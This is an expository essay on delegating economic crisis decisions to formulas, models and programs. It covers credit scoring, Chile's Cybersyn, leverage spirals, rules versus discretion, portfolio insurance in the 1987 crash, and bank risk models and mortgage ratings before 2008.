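# Handing Crisis Decisions to Models and Machines: Precedents from Economic Emergencies, 1987 to 2026

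## What it means to hand a crisis decision to a formula or a machine

In an economic emergency somebody has to decide, usually fast and on poor information, whether to sell, lend, stop trading or pay out money. Since 1987 governments, banks, exchanges and investors have repeatedly let a formula, a statistical model or a computer program settle such decisions, or have followed one so closely that it effectively settled them. Delegation here means letting a model, rule or program settle a decision that a person or body would otherwise make. Some of these systems did what their designers hoped, while others made the emergency worse.

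### Three forms of delegation

Delegation takes three forms, which differ mainly in what a person must do to stop the system.

An advisory model produces an output that people may follow or ignore. For example, a loan officer sees a credit score that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, but may lend even if the score is low. A binding rule is a formula, fixed in advance, whose result takes effect unless someone with authority changes or suspends it. Many state pensions rise each year with prices unless the legislature votes for something else. Under automatic execution, a program acts by itself, often faster than a person could intervene. Small investors use it when they place a stop-loss order, which instructs a broker's computer to sell a share once the price falls to a chosen level. *Driverless Finance* (Allen, 2020) describes high-frequency trading programs that buy and sell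 too fast for human judgement.

An override is a human decision to suspend, change or ignore what the system prescribes. The loan officer can override a credit score just by disagreeing with it. Overriding the pension formula takes a public vote. The investor with a stop-loss order has to cancel it before the price reaches the trigger, which may be impossible in a fast market.

An advisory model can determine the outcome in practice, even though on paper it leaves the most to people. SCHUFA, a German company, sells banks scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman called OQ in the court papers failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, and she asked to see the data. The company told her the score and the general method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the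 decisions. The German court found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases. Based on that finding, the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law when the score plays a determining role in lending. The German court had also noted that if only the bank counted as the decider, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation of the score, and the bank could not give her one because it did not have the details.

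*Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, questions the ruling's premise because credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to decide on the score alone. The point about contracts is fair, but it doesn't show what loan officers actually do, and the ruling covers only cases in which the lender draws heavily on the score.

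People defer to a system when they follow its output without judging for themselves whether it is right, and enough deference turns advice into a decision. One source of deference is automation bias, the habit of trusting automated output over other evidence. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, the economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) expect AI advice to turn into decisions at financial regulators too. Limiting AI to advice may make little practical difference, particularly if an authority's staff cannot understand how the system represents the markets they supervise.

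A system can also matter in an emergency without deciding anything, as Chile's Project Cybersyn did. Salvador Allende's socialist government brought in the British management theorist Stafford Beer in 1971 to design it. The design included telex machines (typewriters that exchange messages over long distances) linking state-run factories, software to flag unusual production figures, an economic simulator and a futuristic operations room. In October 1972 some 40,000 truck owners went on strike and blocked roads. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) recounts that the government set up a command centre in the presidential palace for ministers, party leaders and union representatives, and that by Beer's estimate the telex network carried 2,000 messages a day. The messages reported which roads were open and where fuel and raw materials were short, and people decided where to send the trucks.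 Cosma Shalizi's notes on Medina's book, *Project Cybersyn* (2022), add that this effort seems to have made no use of the forecasting software or the operations room, and that the strike ended in a political compromise that brought generals into the cabinet. *Networked Information and Industrial Output* (Edwards, 2026) estimates that the strike cut industrial output by roughly 9%, and that four sectors to which the government gave priority beat the model's predictions by an average of 17 index points. This is thin evidence that the network helped. Assigning the priority label to sectors at random produces a gap that large about one time in ten, the sectors that did well had other advantages such as military help with distribution, and food and beverages, where the need for coordination was greatest, got no measurable protection. The Observer's headline of January 1973, "Chile Run by Computer",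 was wrong, because any benefit from the network came from informing the people who made the decisions.

### Leverage, margin calls and liquidity

Most of the cases involve borrowed money. Capital is an investor's or a bank's own money, meaning what would remain if it sold everything and repaid its debts. Leverage is the ratio of its total assets to its capital. A trader who borrows to buy shares normally pledges them as security, and the lender advances less than their full price. The trader covers the difference, called the margin, out of capital. If the shares lose value, or the lender decides that they have become riskier, the lender issues a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or securities. A trader who cannot meet the call has to sell assets.

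Futures contracts are a standardized form of the same arrangement. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as a quantity of nickel or a basket of shares, at a set price on a later date. At the start, each side deposits margin, rather than the full price, with a clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers. Each day, the clearing house collects losses from one side and credits them to the other. Someone who deposits $10,000 to buy a contract on $100,000 of shares loses $5,000, half the deposit, if the shares fall by 5% in a day.

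*Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* (Brunnermeier, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of liquidity. Market liquidity is high when a holder can sell an asset without pushing its price down much. Funding liquidity is high when a trader can easily borrow against the asset. The two tend to fail together in a crisis, and an example from the paper shows why. An investor buys $100 million of assets with $10 million of capital and $90 million of loans, a leverage of 10. If the assets then lose 5% of their value, half the capital is gone. To get back to a leverage of 10, the investor must sell $45 million of assets, nearly half of what is left, when the price is low. The last two rows of the table extend the example by one round, assuming that the sale pushes the price down by another 2%.

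| Stage (figures in $ million) | Assets | Loans | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Price falls 5% | 95 | 90 | 5 | 19 |
| Investor sells 45 and repays loans | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| The sale lowers the price by 2% | 49 | 45 | 4 | 12.25 |
| Investor sells another 9 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10 |

An investor with assets worth A who keeps leverage constant at L must sell A × x × (L − 1) after the price falls by a fraction x. At a leverage of 2, a 5% fall forces an investor with $100 million in assets to sell $5 million. An investor without debt has a leverage of 1 and doesn't have to sell.

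This is a feedback loop, in which acting on a signal strengthens it. Here, selling because prices fell pushes prices down further. The loop stops when buyers with spare cash step in. But Brunnermeier notes that the buyers who know the asset best may face the same squeeze, and that others may find it more profitable to wait until the forced selling is over.

Lenders can worsen this loop by raising margins. If they react to the first fall by raising the margin from 10% to 20%, the investor's remaining $5 million supports only $25 million of assets, and the first forced sale grows from $45 million to $70 million. Brunnermeier gives several reasons why lenders raise margins after a fall, even though forced selling may have made the assets a bargain, which would be a reason to lower them. A sudden fall may signal larger price swings ahead, and lenders start to fear that borrowers are pledging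 their worst assets. Some lenders also estimate future swings mechanically from past prices, so a large fall directly raises the next margin requirement. Brunnermeier and Pedersen chart margins rising within days of the stock market crash of October 1987.

Nobody in the example has made a mistake. Each seller takes the market price as given and does not count the losses its selling imposes on everyone else. A rule such as "sell when capital runs short" can therefore be prudent for one firm but ruinous when many firms follow it at the same time.

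### The case for tying one's hands

Speed is the most obvious reason to delegate in an emergency. Margin calls can fall due within hours, and a committee may need a day to meet. Another reason is consistency, since a formula treats the thousandth claimant like the first, while people can tire or panic. A published rule also gives an official a reason to refuse when a bank or a minister asks for a favour.

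Credible commitment is a subtler reason. Kydland and Prescott made the classic argument for it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped them win the Nobel prize in 2004. Milton Friedman had already defended rules by arguing that policymakers know too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers have this knowledge and a goal everyone agrees on, and still find that discretion does worse than rules.

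1. What people do today depends partly on what they expect the government to do later.
2. A government with discretion waits, and then does whatever is best in the situation it faces. By that time people's earlier choices are beyond its reach, so it ignores the effect that the prospect of its decision had on them.
3. People can foresee, at least roughly, how the government will choose, and they act on that beforehand.
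4. The outcome is therefore worse than the government could have secured by binding itself at the start, although every single decision was the best one available when the government made it.

"Rules Rather than Discretion," a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, illustrates the case for rules with a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses are built, the government's best course is to pay for dams and levees. If people knew the government would never build them, they would stay away. But they know it will protect any houses they build, so they build, and army engineers then put up the dams and levees. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the expense of protecting them.

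The paper's main application is inflation. In the model that Kydland and Prescott use, unemployment equals u* + λ(xᵉ − x), where u* is its natural rate, xᵉ the inflation that people expect, x the actual inflation and λ a positive constant. Once people have formed their expectations, a little extra inflation lowers unemployment, so a government with discretion is tempted to create it. People anticipate this and expect higher inflation from the start. On average xᵉ then equals x, so unemployment averages its natural rate and the country gets the inflation with no gain in jobs. A government that promises never to rescue a bank has the flood-plain problem, with risky loans in place of the houses and bank rescues in place of the levees. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a plain-language primer, lists the regulation of banks' safety among the areas where the idea has mattered most.

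Kydland and Prescott's argument supports fixed rules that people can see, which is why they want rules simple enough for anyone to notice a breach. It does not support a program that recalculates the best action each day. Such a program is in the same position as an official with discretion, only faster. Their paper specifically argued against using optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing the best action at each moment, to steer an economy.

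The standard reply is that no rule can cover every crisis, because drafters can write conditions only for circumstances they have thought of. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". But people who expect the government to drop the rule in an emergency will build on the flood plain again. A rule without an exception, though, may force a government to do something that everyone can see is harmful. Neither side has a general solution, and much depends on who may declare the exception and what consequences they face for doing so.

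### What can go wrong with a rule that worked before

The case for trusting a formula or model rests on past experience, and crises are rare. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which the typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, which gives any model little data to learn from. Crises share ingredients such as high leverage and a rush for safe assets, but they differ in the details a model would have to rely on. Model risk, the chance of loss because a model is wrong, out of date or used outside the conditions it was built for, is therefore highest in a crisis, when the stakes are also highest.

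People also change their behaviour once somebody acts on a model. Before the 1970s, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. As Danielsson and Uthemann retell it, governments tried to exploit the pattern, firms and workers changed how they set prices and wages, and the pattern broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart generalised the lesson into a law that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. A signal that predicted trouble while few people watched it can lose its predictive value, or start to cause the trouble, when a whole market trades on it.

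The danger grows when firms share the same systems. Allen warns of "correlation by algorithm", in which many firms hand their decisions to the same few programs and so act alike at the same moment. This is the mechanism in the table above, with many investors instead of one. Allen wrote in early 2020, before the newer financial technology businesses had been through a crisis, and meant the article to balance writing on their benefits. The argument therefore rests more on this mechanism than on observed failures.

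### How the cases were chosen

Each case from 1987 to 2026 involves an economic emergency, a system that made or nearly made an important decision, and records good enough to show who could overrule the system. The cases include private trading systems and government formulas, with successes and failures. Chile's telex network made no decisions and is included only as a comparison.

The record overrepresents failures, however. After a crash, governments commission inquiries that can demand documents and trading data, and investigators may reconstruct events minute by minute. Nobody has a reason to do that work when a formula carries a pension fund or a market through a bad year without incident. Success is also harder to measure than loss, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Edwards's estimate for Chile appeared more than fifty years after the strike. Successful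 overrides are hard to find too, since an official who prevented a loss by ignoring a faulty model may leave no trace beyond a line in the minutes. Counting the failures among these cases therefore doesn't show how often delegation fails. The cases are much better evidence of how it fails and of what the people in charge were able to do once the failure had begun.

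## Portfolio insurance and the stock market crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies' shares, fell by 22.6%. On the worst day of the 1929 crash it had fallen by 12.8%. American shares lost about $1 trillion in value over the four trading days ending that Monday. Investigators soon examined portfolio insurance, a strategy in which pension funds and other large investors used a formula to determine how many shares to hold.

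### How the formula worked

Portfolio insurance is meant to keep a fund above a chosen floor while letting it gain when shares rise. An investor can get the same protection from a put option, a contract that gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. In *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (1988), the economist Robert Shiller traces the strategy to the 1973 paper in which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes worked out how to price options. Their mathematics implied that an investor could imitate a put option by moving money between shares and cash in the right proportions as prices changed.

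The models used in 1987 derived those proportions from option theory, so the proportions also depended on how long the floor had to last and how much the market was likely to swing. The simpler constant-multiple rule omits both factors but leads to the same kind of trading. Under this rule, a fund holds shares worth a fixed multiple of its cushion, the amount by which its value exceeds the floor. A fund worth 100 with a floor of 80 and a multiple of 3 has a cushion of 20, so it holds 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If the market falls 10%, the shares are worth 54 and the cushion shrinks to 14. The fund can then hold only 42 in shares, so it must sell 12.

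| Stage | Shares | Cash | Total | Cushion above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| Prices fall 10% | 54 | 40 | 94 | 14 |
| Fund sells 12 | 42 | 52 | 94 | 14 |
| Prices fall another 10% | 37.8 | 52 | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| Fund sells 8.4 | 29.4 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 9.8 |

These sales follow the same formula as those of the indebted investor in the previous section, with the multiple in place of leverage. So a pension fund with no debts, which could have kept its shares through a fall in prices, traded as if it had borrowed two-thirds of the money to buy them.

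Even if the market returns to its starting level after the first sale, the rule leaves the fund worth 98.7 instead of 100, because the fund held fewer shares on the way up than on the way down. The rule also relies on finding buyers. In a 1993 review of the crash, the economist Peter Fortune points out that such methods suit small price changes and can fail when prices jump. With a multiple of 3, a fall of more than a third between two trades takes the fund below its floor.

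President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms to investigate the crash. Its 1988 report, usually called the Brady report after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, estimated that $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were under portfolio insurance. The fund in the example sold 12 out of 60, or 20% of its shares, after a 10% fall, and the typical model in 1987 called for slightly more. At that rate, portfolio insurers would have to sell $12 billion to $18 billion of shares after a 10% fall in the market. By comparison, about $21 billion of shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange on 19 October, its busiest day up to then.

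Assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987. The task force found that pension funds adopting the strategy typically bought more shares because they thought they could sell quickly if the market fell sharply. On 12 October, the Wall Street Journal reported critics' fear that the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" (quoted in Mark Carlson, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, 2007).

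Portfolio insurance was closer to an advisory model than to automatic execution. Carlson explains that insurers ran their models periodically, because the calculation took time and constant trading cost money, and then traded in batches. Some clients received instructions that they could refuse, while others let the insurer trade for them. However, a client who followed only some of the instructions no longer had the protection it was paying for.

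### How selling in Chicago reached New York

Most insurers preferred to sell futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A fund that sells these futures gains on them when the index falls, which offsets the loss on its shares. Trading futures was also quicker and cheaper than trading shares, and several insurers had no authority over their clients' shares.

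Index arbitrage connected the futures market in Chicago with the stock market in New York. A futures contract and the shares in the index must reach the same value when the contract expires. Until then, the futures price is normally a little above the index. The difference is the interest on the money needed to buy the shares, minus the dividends they pay. Suppose the index stands at 300 and heavy selling pushes the futures down to 297. An arbitrageur buys the futures, sells the shares and gains about 3 when the prices meet. These trades support the futures price but push down share prices, so the selling pressure spreads from Chicago to New York. The New York exchange's DOT system, which sent orders electronically to the trading floor, made it practical to sell a whole basket of stocks at once.

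### From Wednesday to Tuesday

On Wednesday 14 October the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and interest rates rose. The same morning investors learned of a bill in Congress to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and the shares of likely targets tumbled. The Dow lost 95 points. According to the task force, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $530 million of shares on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday, when the Dow lost another 108 points.

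Even so, the insurers had fallen behind on the sales their models required. By Friday's close the market had dropped about 10%, which meant selling at least $12 billion under the models, but insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client that had followed its instructions exactly since Wednesday learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. The task force called the unsold amount an "overhang". Other traders knew roughly how the formulas worked, and some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply once the insurers had finished.

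On Monday morning, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that many specialists, the dealers responsible for particular stocks on the New York exchange, delayed opening trading. At 10:00 a.m., stocks making up 30% of the S&P 500's value were still not trading, according to figures Carlson cites from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market's regulator. The published index still used Friday's prices for those stocks, while the futures had opened on time and much lower. The futures therefore appeared to be trading at a record discount, and arbitrageurs placed orders to sell shares at whatever price they could get. When the stocks opened far lower than the arbitrageurs had expected, they hurried to buy futures to cover themselves, which set off a brief rally.

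Portfolio insurers' sales overwhelmed the rally from about 11:40 a.m. By 2:00 p.m. they had sold roughly another $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares, and the Dow had fallen by almost 9%. One institution sold thirteen batches of shares totalling almost $1.1 billion. By then delays in the DOT system had become so long that many arbitrageurs withdrew. Their withdrawal reduced selling in New York but also removed buyers in Chicago, and the futures sank to 20 points below the index. This discount made shares look expensive and discouraged potential buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

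Over the whole day, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares. In the futures market, portfolio insurers sold the equivalent of $4 billion, including $2.8 billion by three firms. A few mutual funds, whose customers wanted their money back, sold about $900 million of shares.

On Tuesday the Dow gained almost 200 points in the first hour, before portfolio insurers and other traders resumed selling futures. The New York Stock Exchange had barred its member firms from using DOT for their own index arbitrage, so few arbitrageurs were buying in Chicago, and between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. the S&P futures fell by 27%. Trading in many stocks had also stopped. The Chicago Board Options Exchange suspended trading at 11:45 a.m. and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange followed at 12:15 p.m. With the futures market shut, most insurers could not sell, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45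 minutes. It lost almost 100 points in the half hour after the futures reopened. Several large companies then announced share buybacks, and the Dow closed up 102 points.

The futures halt is the closest thing to an experiment in the episode, since shares rose when most portfolio insurers could not sell and fell when they could. But the halt also removed an alarming futures price from traders' screens, and anyone who wanted to buy the market could only buy shares. The rally therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the formulas. The task force later recommended circuit breakers, including coordinated trading halts across the linked markets.

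### How far insurers departed from their models

Portfolio insurers sold about $5.8 billion of shares and futures on Monday. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms described this as a small fraction of what their formulas required. It estimated that the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode. Its trading records, which leave out smaller transactions, show that insurers sold about $11 billion more than they bought, between a third and just over half of the required amount.

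Some of the shortfall arose because insurers could not trade fast enough, and some because people decided to stop. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, interviewed managers of the most active pension funds. The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) recounts how differently they reacted:

- One manager sold futures on Monday until the firm reached the limit that the exchange allowed it. A large pension fund among its clients then ended its insurance programme, but still had the manager sell more futures over the following days, until they covered half its portfolio.
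- Another pension fund stopped selling at around noon, although its model continued to recommend sales. The futures looked so cheap that selling them would have made the insurance much more expensive, and with prices arriving late the staff did not know what the fund's shares were worth. On later days they sold when the discount narrowed and stopped when it widened.
- A third fund refused to sell futures at a discount on Monday but sold some shares.
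- A small fund completed most of its planned sales on Monday. It changed course the next day and bought futures, cutting the protected part of its portfolio from about 85% to 40%.

Even the inventors of portfolio insurance overrode it at LOR, the firm that first marketed it. According to the magazine Financial History (2018), LOR's trader told Hayne Leland, a Berkeley professor and one of the firm's three partners, at about 2:00 p.m. New York time that he was getting behind. He said he needed to sell even more heavily to carry out the strategy, but "I think the market would go to zero if I did that." Leland told him not to sell more heavily.

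The funds probably gained by stopping their sales. The S&P futures later settled near the level they had reached before Monday's midday slide, so anyone who sold at the discounts of Monday afternoon or Tuesday got a poor price. Nobody could have known this at the time, and a fund that stopped selling no longer had a dependable floor if the market kept falling. Other investors benefited in any case, because each sale an insurer skipped reduced the selling pressure in a market with few buyers.

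### Did the formulas cause the crash?

According to the task force, the news of 14 October started the decline, which was turned into a crash by the "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" of portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds, and by traders who sold in anticipation of this selling. The SEC was more cautious. Shiller quotes its conclusion that strategies using futures were not the sole cause but were "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines".

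CFTC staff rejected what they called the cascade theory, in which insurers sell futures, arbitrageurs pass the selling on to the stock market, and the lower share prices make insurers sell again. The staff collected trading data from sixteen firms and compared insurers' and arbitrageurs' selling in half-hour intervals. On Monday 19 October, index arbitrage accounted for only about 6% of trading on the New York exchange, and it had mostly stopped before the steepest part of the fall. Insurers' heaviest futures sales did not coincide with the weakest prices. The staff also built an index from stocks that were actually trading, and found that much of the futures' discount to the stock index on Monday morning was an illusion. At 10:00 a.m. traders saw a discount of 10 to 12 points, but the actual discount was close to zero because share prices had already fallen about as far as the futures.

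The CFTC staff added that if technical selling had pushed shares below their real value, prices should have recovered when that selling stopped. A week later the Dow stood only 55 points above its October 19 close, even though index arbitrage had almost ceased.

These findings are good evidence against a strict sequence of futures sales, arbitrage and more futures sales, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that insurers' selling deepened the fall. The CFTC's survey shows that portfolio insurance accounted for 39.9 million shares sold directly in New York on 19 October, without arbitrage. That was slightly more than the 37.5 million sold through index arbitrage. A half-hourly comparison would also miss traders who sold because they expected the insurers to sell. The two inquiries' estimates of the amounts sold also differ less than their percentages do. The CFTC put hedgers' sales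 at 20% of Monday's S&P futures volume and the task force put insurers' sales at over 40%, largely because the task force's figure excludes market makers, the dealers who buy and sell for their own accounts all day.

Fortune reviews another test, by the economist Santoni, who used minute-by-minute prices from that Monday. Futures prices tended to move before share prices, as the cascade theory predicts. The theory also requires changes in share prices to lead to later changes in futures prices, completing the loop, but Santoni found no such effect. Late reporting of share trades may have distorted this result. Also, insurers who ran their models periodically and traded in batches were unlikely to produce a minute-by-minute response.

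The CFTC's alternative explanation, that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth, also has difficulties. Fortune uses a standard valuation formula in which the ratio of share prices to earnings is 1/(r − g), where r is the return that investors require and g is the expected growth of earnings. At a ratio of 20, a rise of one percentage point in r lowers prices by roughly 20%. Long-term interest rates rose from 9.92% to 10.24% between Tuesday and Friday, which would justify a fall of about 6.4%, but prices fell about 10%. Fortune found no fundamental cause large enough to explain Monday's fall. He also cites Seyhun's study of more than 6,000 firms, which found that company insiders bought unusually heavily that October, although they should have been the first to notice a drop in their firms' value.

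Shiller doubts that portfolio insurance changed investors' behaviour very much. Right after the crash he surveyed 605 individual and 284 institutional investors. Only 5.5% of the institutions said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% of the institutions and 10.1% of the wealthy individuals had some policy of selling after a fall. Investors had cut their losses long before there was a formula for it, so many who bought portfolio insurance might have sold anyway. About half of the institutions and a third of the individuals had thought or talked about 1929 in the days before the crash. Shiller suggests that many, with 1929 in mind, took the first large falls as the start of another such crash.

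However, the survey counts investors rather than dollars, and a few very large sellers can matter more than hundreds of small ones. An investor with a rule of thumb for cutting losses also has more room to hesitate than one whose adviser has just prescribed selling 70% of a portfolio. In the formulas' favour, Shiller adds that turning a vague habit into a published method lets other traders foresee the selling and profit by offsetting it, though in October 1987 several traders who foresaw the selling sold ahead of it instead.

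Foreign markets provide the best evidence that a crash could happen without portfolio insurance, which was largely an American practice. Fortune summarises the economist Richard Roll's comparison of 22 countries' stock markets from 1981 onwards, in which October 1987 was the only month when all of them fell. The American market fell less than others did, and Roll found no significant link between the size of a country's fall and whether it traded index futures or options. But the markets were not independent of one another, and the task force thought it predictable that others would follow New York. London was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, but part of that drop was a delayed reaction to New York's fall on Friday, when a storm had kept London's market closed.

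The formulas probably made the fall in New York and Chicago faster and deeper on Monday and Tuesday, when a few firms were trying to sell more than the market could absorb. The evidence as a whole suggests that they didn't start the decline and don't explain why share prices settled at a lower level around the world.

### The Federal Reserve's response

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, relied on the judgement of its officials, who were not well placed to exercise it on Monday morning. Financial History notes that Gerald Corrigan, president of the New York Fed, was in Caracas, and that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, had packed for a midday flight to Dallas. Before the stock market opened on Tuesday, the Fed announced "its readiness to serve as a source of liquidity".

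The most urgent problem was margin. Because of Monday's losses, the clearing house of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange made margin calls about ten times the average size, Carlson reports. It collected from the losers well before it paid the winners, so trading firms needed large bank loans just as the banks were growing nervous about lending to them. Two New York investment banks waited until late on Tuesday afternoon for about $1.5 billion that the clearing house owed them. The delay fed false rumours that the clearing house was insolvent, which kept some investors from trading.

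Fed officials telephoned the heads of the large New York banks and urged them to keep lending. Citicorp's chairman said his bank's loans to securities firms, normally $200 million to $400 million, reached $1.4 billion on Tuesday after a call from Corrigan. The Fed also supplied banks with cash by buying government securities, which lowered the overnight interest rate between banks from over 7.5% on Monday to around 7% on Tuesday. It relaxed its limits on lending Treasury securities from its own holdings, because traders needed them as collateral and other owners had become reluctant to lend them.

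The effect of these steps is hard to separate from that of the companies' share purchases. Carlson judges that the bank loans were vital to opening the markets on Tuesday, but also notes that trading was at its most disorderly that day, after the Fed's announcement. The help may also have created a problem similar to the flood-plain one, since firms that received it in 1987 had reason to count on it in the next crisis.

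On Wednesday, First Options of Chicago, a large clearing firm on the options exchange, needed a great deal of money because some of its customers could not meet their margin calls. The Fed enabled the firm's parent, the bank Continental Illinois, to provide the money. Without it, First Options would probably not have opened.

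## Bank risk models and credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Portfolio insurance directly set the size of a fund's shareholdings. The risk models that large banks relied on before 2008 instead estimated how much a bank might lose, and managers and regulators used the estimates to decide how much it could hold and how much capital it needed. When American house prices fell, banks lost tens of billions of dollars on securities that, by the models' estimates, carried almost no risk. The banks had built up these holdings over months and years, so managers and regulators had far more time to overrule the estimates than the pension funds had to overrule portfolio insurance in October 1987.

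### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. Suppose a bank holds a $1 billion portfolio with a daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) of 1%, or $10 million. If returns follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), they fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below their average on one day in a hundred. The one-day 99% VaR is therefore 2.33 × $10 million, or about $23 million. The bank should expect to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year.

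Managers liked VaR because it expressed the risk of shares, bonds and currencies in the same unit. This let them set a limit for each trading desk and add up the risk of the whole firm, but VaR leaves out a lot of information about risk.

Value at risk (VaR) does not measure losses beyond its cut-off. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a rare event, earning a small premium on 99.5% of days and losing $200 million on the other 0.5%. The loss occurs less often than one day in a hundred, so the 99% VaR is zero, and the position uses none of the desk's risk limit.

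A one-day VaR also assumes that the bank can sell or hedge within a day. If the bank needs ten days, and each day's price move is independent of the last, the VaR is multiplied by the square root of ten, which brings it to about $74 million. Adjusting for a longer period does not help when a market has no buyers.

Banks estimate volatility from past prices, so their value-at-risk (VaR) figures are low after a calm period. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a report by seven regulators from five countries, examined eleven large banks and securities firms. In the third quarter of 2007, each firm lost more than its VaR on between two and sixteen days. With an accurate 99% VaR, this would happen on less than one day per quarter on average. When the firms recalculated VaR with the new market data, most of the figures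 rose by 30% to 80%.

### How mortgage pools became AAA securities

A lender can sell its mortgages by putting thousands of them into a pool and selling securities that pass on the borrowers' payments. Banks divided these securities into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order, to make some of them safer than the mortgages themselves. In a $100 million pool, for example, a junior tranche might take the first $5 million of losses, a middle tranche the next $15 million and a senior tranche the rest, so holders of the senior tranche would lose nothing until the pool had lost $20 million. Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), gave senior tranches AAA, their highest grade, even when the pool held subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records.

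The safety of a senior tranche depends heavily on whether borrowers default together. If each borrower has an independent 5% chance of default, close to 5% of a large pool will default. If defaults all depend on house prices, fewer than 5% of borrowers may default in most periods and far more in a few.

The one-factor Gaussian copula is a simple model of this dependence. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek derived the version for large pools in 1987, and a paper by David Li made the Gaussian copula popular with credit traders after 2000.

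1. Each borrower i has a score Aᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ. M stands for the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and Zᵢ for the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution. The correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely any two borrowers' scores move together.
2. A borrower defaults if the score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), a threshold chosen so that the average probability of default is p. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.
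3. In a very large pool, individual luck averages out. For a given M, the share of borrowers who default is Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ)).
4. The economy is worse than M = −3.09 only one time in a thousand. Putting that value into the formula gives the 99.9th percentile of the default rate.

With a 5% default probability, Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.645. At a correlation of 0.1, the expression inside the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.316 × 3.09) / 0.949 = −0.70, which gives a default rate of 24%. At a correlation of 0.4, it is (−1.645 + 0.632 × 3.09) / 0.775 = 0.40, which gives a default rate of 66%.

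The table also shows the chance that the senior tranche in the example loses money, assuming the lender recovers half of each defaulted loan. Under that assumption, the tranche loses money when more than 40% of borrowers default.

| Correlation | Median default rate | 99.9th percentile default rate | Chance of a loss on the senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 24% | 1 in 220,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 38% | 1 in 1,300 |
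| 0.3 | 2.5% | 52% | 1 in 225 |
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 66% | 1 in 90 |

The average default rate is 5% in every row. An analyst who gets the average right can still misjudge the senior tranche's risk by a factor of more than 2,000 by choosing the wrong correlation. Past data may not reveal the mistake, because a higher correlation lowers the median default rate, so a pool whose borrowers are likely to fail together has fewer defaults than average most of the time.

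Banks then pooled middle tranches from many mortgage deals and divided the new pool into tranches again, creating a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). Rating agencies again rated much of the CDO AAA. The top tranche, called super senior, ranked ahead of the other AAA tranches, and banks considered it almost risk-free.

Suppose that each middle tranche in a CDO absorbs its own mortgage pool's losses from 10% to 13%, and that the super-senior slice makes up the top 60% of the CDO. If every pool loses 10%, the CDO loses nothing. At 11.2%, the lower slices are wiped out, but the super-senior slice is still repaid in full. At 13%, less than two percentage points higher, the super-senior slice is worthless too. Buying tranches from many pools protects the CDO only if the pools do badly at different times.

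In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee listed inaccurate rating models among the causes of inflated credit ratings. It also criticised the rating agencies' assumptions about correlation and their use of inadequate data on loan performance.

### How the outputs set required capital

VaR is an advisory model inside a bank, because managers can ignore it. International capital rules made it part of a binding requirement, for which the bank itself supplied the key number.

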